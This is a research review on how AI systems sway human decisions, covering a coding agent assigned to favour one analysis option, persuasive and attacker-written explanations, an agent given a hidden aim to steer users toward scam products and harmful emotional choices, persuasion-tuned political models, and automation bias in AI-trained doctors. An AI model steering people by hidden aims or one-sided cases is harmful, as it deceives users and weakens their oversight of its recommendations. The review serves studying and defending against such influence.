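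The researchers had told this agent not to mislead anyone, and they attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one. An analyst trained to recognize manipulation who read the agent's messages closely would probably have found no manipulative tactics, and might have trusted the agent more as a result.

Readers can't tell that a message is one-sided unless they know another option exists or ask about one. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Training for this problem would teach a habit, such as asking for the best case against each recommendation, and would rely less on a list of persuasive tactics. The trial didn't test that habit. The habit could plausibly have worked here because the agent was instructed to stay honest, but an agent following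 an attacker's instructions might give a weak case for the other side.

A team can also instruct the agent to answer this question without being asked. Turner suggests using AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, to tell the agent to point out each such choice and explain why an analyst might decide differently. The researchers propose that agents give the best argument for every option, or ask for the person's own assessment first.

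Telling analysts that the agent is biased may not protect them from its influence. No group in the trial received such a warning, but Requarth describes a related experiment in *Science Advances* (2026). Participants wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference. Most of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The result may not hold for specialists who can check an argument against data, because the essays were about contested social issues.

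### Whether following the agent was a mistake

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual autonomy. This is right for any single choice. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses nothing by accepting the agent's choice, and saves time. Such indifference could explain much of the 86%, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

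The cooperative has more reason to complain. It paid for an expert's recommendation, and no one told it that different reasonable choices could have reversed that recommendation. Analysts working alone also make somewhat arbitrary choices, out of training or habit, but their habits differ, and when two of them disagree, the client learns that the answer is uncertain.

That warning could disappear if everyone uses the same agent. The researchers also ran the agent without assigning it a side, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Choosing at random, it would have made any given set of five two-way choices in about 3% of runs (1 in 32). Several teams could therefore ask the same agent, get the same recommendation and treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers'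 warning that AI preferences nobody chose could influence policy and the direction of research.

Because neither option was wrong, the trial could measure reliance but not overreliance or discrimination, so it doesn't show whether the same analysts would have rejected a bad recommendation. The available error figures instead compare working with an agent to working without one. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without one, and the median times were 65 and 90 minutes respectively. The 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused either difference.

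In July 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi released five experiments that tested the effect of deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. The wrong suggestions made them much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. So people follow an AI to wrong answers as well as in harmless choices between two good options, although these experiments did not test specialists on a professional task.

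### No participant had a neutral agent

All 50 analysts worked with an agent that was assigned to favor one of two options in every decision. The trial therefore compares arguments for one option with arguments for the other, not with a neutral message. The runs in which the agent had no assigned side had no human participants, and the 11 people who worked alone were not a random sample.

As a result, the 72 points combine several possible causes. The agent usually spoke first, gave reasons for its own option and left out the reasons for the other. It was also writing the code, so accepting its method was probably less work than asking for a different one. KIberblick attributes the result to anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974 as the tendency for the first figure mentioned to pull later judgments towards it. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect. In one study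 that Requarth cites, rolls of loaded dice shifted the sentences that German legal professionals chose. Anchoring may have contributed here too, but the agent's suggestions were relevant and came with reasons, so analysts could have followed them without that bias.

To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would need to give some analysts a bare suggestion, such as "use yield per hectare", and others the same suggestion with a persuasive argument. If both groups followed it equally often, the argument would have made no difference. A third group, shown the best case for each option and no recommendation, would show what analysts choose when the agent doesn't take a side.

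The researchers made the leans strong so that they could measure them, and influence in everyday work may be weaker. They also used a single task with synthetic data, and almost a third of the participants had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Even a weaker lean would differ from neutral wording. If a bare suggestion from the agent would have produced most of the 72 points, removing persuasive language would do little to protect readers.

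## Experiments with neutral, persuasive, warm and emotional wording

The trial with analysts couldn't isolate the effect of the agent's wording. Other researchers have varied the wording, sometimes while keeping the advice the same. They generally found that flattery, warmth and emotional appeals added little to an AI's influence or reduced it. Plain explanations and large numbers of facts had more effect, which is evidence against guidance that treats emotion as a main danger.

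### The same prediction with different explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closest to the test the guidance needs. They recruited 320 people online and asked each to make 20 judgments with help from GPT-4o. Half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, using a table of facts such as study time and absences. The other half used census data to judge whether a person's income was above a set level. GPT-4o's predictions were right for a little over two-thirds of the students and about three-quarters of the incomes.

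A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each case had the same prediction in every version, and the explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty. The extremely persuasive ones contained some exaggerated and manipulative language, so the researchers note that the styles differed in more than persuasiveness. But this makes the experiment more useful for testing advice that warns against such language.

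Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (*p* = 0.44), although the researchers had expected people to follow the predictions more often, and to judge less accurately, as the explanations became more persuasive. Reliance did differ (*p* = 0.03), but the only significant difference between any two groups was that participants who read a neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase with persuasive explanations was marginally significant (*p* < 0.09). Reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

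These results are evidence against the claim that persuasive wording adds risk, at least compared with a neutral explanation. The neutral explanation had already raised reliance, and there is no sign that a stronger style raised it further. A team that rewrote its agent's explanations in neutral language might therefore see about as many approvals as before. To reduce reliance, it would have to remove the explanations, which would also remove reasons that a reviewer could check.

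The researchers also ran analyses they had not planned in advance, and these results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Participants who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and the gap narrowed. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree without helping them judge when they should.

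People followed more wrong predictions without becoming less accurate, which can happen if they also follow more right ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance by five points for right and wrong predictions alike. Accuracy then improves by two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), a change that an experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss. But by the formula given earlier for the harm from errors, the explanation would do net harm wherever a wrongful approval is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal (0.7 / 0.3). Finding no change in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation is safe to use in high-stakes work.

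In another exploratory result, participants took longest to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. Timing started only when the full explanation was on the screen, so the time the text took to appear doesn't explain the delay. Some people may still have been reading, while others may have doubted what they read. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy after reading persuasive (22.5%) or extremely persuasive explanations (23.8%) than after neutral ones (31.2%) or the prediction alone (30.0%), though these differences were not statistically significant.

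The participants had two advantages over a manager reviewing an altered invoice. They could see the facts of each case beside the prediction, and they learned after every judgment whether they had been right. A manager who approves a bad payment may not find out for weeks.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Every explanation in that experiment supported what GPT-4o had actually predicted. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) instead studied an attacker who controls the explanation and wants people to trust a wrong answer. The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong.

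The researchers varied four features of the explanations: the type of reasoning, the type of evidence, the tone and the visual presentation. Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently, in nearly every subject. A neutral tone generally did better than a flattering or emotional one, particularly in technical subjects. Fan and colleagues conclude that these attacks work best when they "look like expert communication rather than overt manipulation".

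The evidence about citations is stronger than the evidence about tone. The researchers ranked combinations of features by how much people trusted wrong answers compared with right ones. Six of the ten highest-ranked combinations used a neutral tone, but so did six of the ten lowest. The 126 possible combinations (7 × 3 × 3 × 2) shared about 6,150 ratings of wrong answers, an average of roughly 49 each, so chance probably explains some of the ranking. It is safer to conclude that a neutral tone didn't protect people than that it made them more vulnerable.

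The paper's main result is that trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). This comparison covers only the ratings that people said they based on the explanation, about 65% of the total. It leaves out people who recognised an error from their own knowledge. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, right answers received about 0.4 points more trust, so participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

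That ability depended heavily on the question. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in business (5.07 against 4.56) and in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76). The statistical tests treat every rating as independent, although each person gave 40, so they make the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, the pattern is plausible, and it is bad for approvals because a good explanation matters most when readers can't judge the answer without it, which is also when an organisation most needs their judgment.

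The participants only rated their trust and didn't have to approve anything, and a person can trust an answer moderately and still check it before acting. The AI they used was also wrong three times out of four, and their average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. People who use an agent with a good record have less reason to become wary.

### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

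An attacker could also give an agent a hidden aim and let it choose the words. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants considered either purchases or emotional problems. Those considering purchases chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop, each from four options. One option in each case suited the stated needs and budget. The others included a product with signs of a scam and a cheap one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. The emotional problems included a conflict with a close friend, where the harmful options were to withdraw, to vent or to blame oneself.

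Participants rated the options, talked with an agent running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The researchers told one agent to help the user without bias. They gave a second agent the hidden aim of steering the user to a harmful option, with 100 points for a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best option. A third agent had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

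| Decisions | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of harmful moves for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim added more than 25 percentage points, and the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. With the list, though, the agent changed people's ratings of the purchases more and their ratings of the emotional options less.

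Manipulative wording may still have an effect, because the agent without the list may have used many of the same tactics anyway. The researchers had told it to consider the user's personality, emotions and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy. Sabour and colleagues do show that an attacker needs no expertise in manipulation and only has to give the agent a harmful aim, which a ban on emotional language would not change.

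The agent with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. It tried to make the user feel good in about 30% of its replies on purchases and 46% of those on emotional problems. It used urgency in only 3% of its replies on purchases, and guilt in 2.4%. A reader watching for pressure would have found little in most of these conversations.

The list of tactics may have made the agent's hidden aim easier to notice. Without being asked, some participants suggested in their comments on the purchases that the agent had an ulterior motive. The share was 28.9% with the list, 13.2% with the hidden aim alone and zero with the neutral agent. These percentages fit groups of 38, which would mean 11 people and five, so the difference between the two manipulative agents is tentative. Most people with either manipulative agent did not mention an ulterior motive, and 79% of those choosing purchases with the list-of-tactics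 agent described it as helpful.

### Praise, emojis and personal references

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) is the best test of warmth. In the study, 407 people in the UK set a budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants made a first decision, questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, and then decided again. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prewritten arguments with everyone, so any difference between groups had to come from the presentation.

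In the warm version, the assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. In the contextualised version, it explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale of 0 to 100.

The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding only warmth reduced its effect by about 7 points, and so did adding only personal references. Adding both reduced it by 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.285). This pattern is hard to explain. The researchers suggest, among other possibilities, that emojis may make a source look less competent and that analogies with a person's hobby may dilute arguments about floods.

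These reductions may not be real. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect somewhat bigger effects, and significant estimates from samples that are too small tend to shrink when the experiment is repeated. When the researchers adjusted for answer length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant. The experiment found no evidence that warmth made the assistant more persuasive. The developer of the health-tracking agent may have had good reasons to choose plain step counts over congratulations, but the experiment doesn't suggest that users will question the plain version more.

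Neither warmth nor personal references had a detectable effect on the decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it then approved it. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so a few people may have changed their minds because they were asked twice. But if that were the main cause, the two percentages should have been closer. The assistant's arguments most likely persuaded people however they were presented, although it never openly disagreed with the experts or recommended a decision.

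Yazan and colleagues also found that people who rated themselves more familiar with AI followed the assistant more often, although they trusted its competence less. This is only a correlation, and self-rated familiarity may partly measure confidence. Still, it is a reason not to assume that staff who know more about AI, or think they do, will follow it less.

### Facts compared with appeals to feeling

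*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest comparison of persuasive methods. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, AI models tried to change people's opinions on political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their own experience before making a case.

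The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual never added more than one point. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

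*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, supports the same conclusion. Its revised version counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI, and about 12 under limits on speed and length that eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. People also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood. The AI's advantage didn't come from forceful language, since it used fewer words such as "definitely" than the human persuaders.

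The number of claims closely predicted average persuasion across the 13 conditions (*R*² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself. The restricted AI was slower as well as briefer, and the debaters differed from ordinary participants in other ways too. It's also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each might add a little, one might suit the listener, or the number itself might make the case look strong. The last possibility is the most worrying for an approver, because a long list of accurate but irrelevant facts would then make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

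We can reconcile these results with those of Marusich and colleagues, who detected no difference in effect between neutral and persuasive explanations of about the same length. In the political experiments, the amount of material changed and so did people's opinions. Style seems to matter less than content. If so, limiting the length of an agent's output might reduce its influence more than a rule on tone would, but it could also cut the one fact that shows the recommendation is wrong.

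A donation experiment in the same 2026 paper suggests that facts and feelings are harder to separate than the guidance assumes. Hackenburg and colleagues invited people to give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, yet people rated it above the canvassers on emotional effect and on every other way of encouraging donations in the questionnaire. Facts can move people even when the wording is neutral. For example, a manager will feel pressure when an agent accurately reports that a late payment will leave a supplier's staff unpaid.

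These experiments provide less evidence about fear and urgency than about warmth. Storytelling and moral appeals are not the same as a false deadline. The emotional explanations in Fan and colleagues' experiment offered reassurance, the warm assistant in the flood experiment offered praise, and the manipulative shopping agent rarely used urgency. The guidance may well be wrong that friendliness makes people approve bad actions and still be right about urgent claims, such as an agent saying that deliveries will stop at noon.

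### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, software checked by professional fact-checkers rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. But the most persuasive instruction, which was to use facts and evidence, made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

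Hackenburg and colleagues also tuned models to persuade. In one method, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. Among open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and slightly lowered the share of accurate claims, by 2.2 points. In another method, the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not detectably improve persuasion.

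The false claims don't appear to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appeared because a model under pressure to produce many facts runs out of good ones. This could also happen to an honest agent. A company that tuned its agent to win more approvals, perhaps because refusals looked like failures, would be using a similar method and could end up with longer, less reliable explanations even if nobody meant to deceive.

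In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. But they were in the middle of a chat and had little reason to look anything up. A manager who has to check one account number has an easier task than a reader with 37 claims about immigration, if the manager knows which of the agent's claims to check.

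The political results may overstate an agent's influence, because many approval screens show only a message, and a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But the results may also understate it. Simon argues that AI persuasion will have a limited effect in everyday life because it is difficult to get people's attention, whereas an agent that asks for approval already has the manager's attention, since the work can't continue until the manager answers.

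Persuasion also tends to fade. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is reassuring about politics, but a payment takes effect as soon as the manager approves it.

### Why people argue less with an AI

People may resist persuasion less when they believe it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

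Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. Participants in pilot studies described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded, or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all. People have little reason to argue with something they think can't be persuaded, and if they don't argue, they don't come up with the objections that would have protected their own view. The long, fast replies in the political experiments may have had a similar effect by leaving people less time to think of objections.

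This would apply to almost every approval, because the person always knows the recommendation comes from an AI. It also fits the BCG consultants, most of whom apparently never challenged GPT-4. But Tomaino's participants had nothing to look up, so his experiments can't show whether people who argue less also check less.

### Participants with little at stake

Almost all participants in these experiments were ordinary members of the public, usually recruited online. They answered questions about strangers, invented products, a fictional city or their own opinions. A few had real money at stake, but never more than £1. Only some of the tasks had wrong answers, which determines what each result can show about bad approvals.

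| Experiment | Task | Was there a right answer? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | Predict a student's result or a person's income | Yes | How often people followed right and wrong predictions |
| Fan and colleagues | Judge an AI's answers to exam questions | Yes | Self-reported trust |
| Sabour and colleagues | Choose a product or a response to an emotional problem | The researchers designed one option to be best | Change in preferred option |
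| Yazan and colleagues | Decide on a budget in an invented city | No | Decision and confidence in experts |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Discuss a political issue | No | Change of opinion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Discuss a political issue or a charity | No | Change of opinion, or donation |
| Tomaino | Discuss an everyday matter of opinion | No | Counterargument and change of opinion |

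Only Marusich and colleagues kept the recommendation fixed, varied the wording and counted how often people accepted wrong recommendations. Their analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so there is very little direct evidence on the central claim in the guidance, and what there is doesn't support it. The other experiments mainly show what makes an AI influential.

Professionals might be harder to mislead. In the experiment with wrong answers, people who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers much less than right ones, and participants with a bachelor's or master's degree told them apart better than those with less formal education. A finance manager knows what a supplier's invoices normally look like and may lose their job over a false one. But the analysts working with a coding agent were also professionals, and they usually sided with it. Knowledge helps only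 if the message contains something the reader can recognise as wrong, and an altered account number looks like any other account number.

Routine could make professionals easier to mislead. A participant in an experiment makes a few dozen judgments, while a manager may approve payments from the same agent every day for a year, nearly all of them correct. If the manager stops reading the agent's explanations, the wording might have less effect, but the manager would also be less likely to notice a warning in them.

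The low stakes may matter most for emotional wording. Participants had no reason to fear a flood in a fictional city, and none would have had to explain a missed delivery to a real customer. Fear and urgency could be much more effective on a person with a real deadline, so the weak results for emotional wording may not carry over to the people the guidance is meant to protect. Researchers could test this by giving groups of finance staff the same genuine and altered invoices, with the same recommendations in plain wording for one group, fact-heavy wording for another and urgent wording for a third. Staff could check any account number, but each check would take time. The number of altered invoices each group paid would show whether the wording mattered, and the number of checks would show whether it worked by convincing people or by hurrying them.

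## Doctors trained in AI who received wrong advice

The guidance also recommends training, and the closest test of AI literacy training comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received some wrong advice from ChatGPT scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received its unaltered advice, so the course did not fully protect them. It is unknown whether the course helped at all, because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

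### Twenty hours of training and six cases

The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). For each one, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

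The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six vignettes. A registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists these errors as "hallucinations", the usual term for plausible but false output from a language model, but ChatGPT might never have made them in ordinary use.

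*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. For each patient, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. On most items, a partly correct answer earned one point and a fully correct answer earned two. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

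The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). The trial was small, but even the smallest differences in these intervals are large enough to matter to patients.

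### How much of the drop was harm

These averages appear to cover all six vignettes, although only three had wrong advice, so the effect on those three was probably larger. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered vignettes, the group with some wrong advice scored about 62% on the other three (2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7), a drop of 23 points. The same calculation for the most likely diagnosis also gives about 62%, a drop of 29 points. On this estimate, the doctors usually reached the right diagnosis even when ChatGPT's was wrong, though some of them hadn't consulted it.

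Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but some of it may be because right advice helped the comparison group. The study compared doctors given wrong advice with doctors given right advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT. If a doctor would score 70% alone, 85% with right advice and 62% with wrong advice, then wrong advice causes only 8 points of the 23-point drop, and the other 15 come from not having right advice. If the same doctor would score 80% alone, wrong advice causes 18 of the 23 points.

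Studies that also test clinicians without AI suggest that wrong AI output harms their performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its unaided level. Wrong advice therefore probably harmed the performance of the doctors in Pakistan too, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

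### Nobody without the course

The trial supports the claim that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of AI literacy training, but not the stronger claim that such training is useless. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss and is well worth teaching. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost 10, the course increased the loss, perhaps because lessons in writing prompts made doctors more comfortable relying on ChatGPT. The trial's result is consistent with all three possibilities.

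Sánchez makes the same criticism and found no other randomised trial that bears on whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. The review covered four databases, last searched in August 2026, but one person chose the studies, so it could have missed some. Still, no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive AI literacy training or no training and then measured how often they accepted wrong advice.

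In other studies, too, all the participants were taught about AI, so these studies can't measure what the teaching achieved. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested how access to a language model affected 60 doctors who had already studied AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, began with a lecture on what AI can and can't do.

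A better trial would give right advice to some trained and untrained doctors and partly wrong advice to others, then test whether wrong advice lowered scores less among the trained doctors. This takes far more participants. If Qazi and colleagues had split their 44 doctors into four groups of 11, the margin of error on that comparison would have been about 11 points either way, double the margin on their main result. The trial could not have reliably detected the benefit of a course that cut the loss from 14 points to 7. They would have needed roughly 240 doctors to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

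The trial would also have to report separately on cases where the AI was right, since a course that only made doctors more suspicious could lead them to reject correct advice that would have helped patients. Doctors already miss some of that benefit. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex vignettes, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

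### Medical experience and wrong suggestions

Medical knowledge might protect doctors better than knowledge of AI does. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases do, and training people out of biases has had inconsistent results. Two breast-imaging experiments compared doctors with different levels of experience, and their results for the most experienced doctors were very different.

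In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional cases as text reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each report included an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, which either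 matched the radiologists' judgment or was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

| Doctors | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
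| Mammograms: very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Written cases: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Written cases: residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |

In both experiments, the more experienced doctors lost less accuracy. But very experienced radiologists still lost almost 37 points on the mammograms, while residents in their last two years lost almost nothing on the written cases. The tasks were different, which probably explains much of this gap. A written report describes what is in the image, so a resident who knows the rules can work out the next step and see that the AI's estimate doesn't fit. Someone reading a mammogram has to decide what is there, and a wrong suggestion can influence that judgment. The mammogram experiment also began with ten correct suggestions, which may have built trust, whereas half of the estimates in the written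 cases were badly wrong.

The junior residents did worst on cancers whose likelihood the AI had underestimated. They chose the right next step for 23 of 25 cancers when the AI's estimate was right and for 12 of 25 when it was too low. Even with a right estimate, they put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group, so some of their difficulty was unrelated to the AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues estimate that the senior residents had about 90% lower odds of following a wrong suggestion than the junior residents, but this figure is uncertain because each group had only ten people.

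"Training level" in that study means years of medical training. Neither experiment taught anyone about AI, so the results aren't evidence for AI courses. At most, they suggest that people who approve an agent's actions should know the work well. But an altered account number can look as plausible to an experienced finance manager as to a new one.

### Doubting the AI and finding its error

The residents often noticed when the AI was wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in its estimate was 4 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. But they didn't always reject an estimate they doubted. When residents put a case in the correct BI-RADS group despite a wrong AI estimate, 19.4% of their recommended next steps still followed that estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents were delegating responsibility for the decision. Fear of missing a cancer could also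 have made a needless biopsy seem safer.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found a similar gap between trust and decisions. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A course judged by whether people trust AI less afterwards could therefore look successful without preventing many bad decisions.

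AI literacy training mainly teaches that language models make convincing mistakes, but a doctor with a patient needs to know whether this particular recommendation is one of them. If Qazi and colleagues had told their participants that exactly three of the six recommendations were wrong, the doctors would still have had to work through each case to find the errors, with an average of 12.5 minutes for each. The scoring already required them to list findings against every diagnosis they considered, a habit that a course in critical evaluation would encourage, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

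Time pressure matters more when an answer is hard to check. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped doctors more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a mammogram, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but Liu and colleagues report that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

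If this is right, AI literacy training should help most when it teaches people a quick check they wouldn't otherwise make. A finance manager who learns that an agent can take an account number from a tampered invoice has a reason to call the supplier, and the call takes a few minutes. The same course would do less for the manager who approved the deletion of 40,000 customer accounts, because finding that problem meant reconsidering how the agent had defined "inactive".

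The tendency to defer may also have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Learning how language models fail might not change how a doctor treats confident advice in general.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether information about the AI's accuracy helped trained doctors. All 72 participants had studied AI, and three of the six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different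 families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

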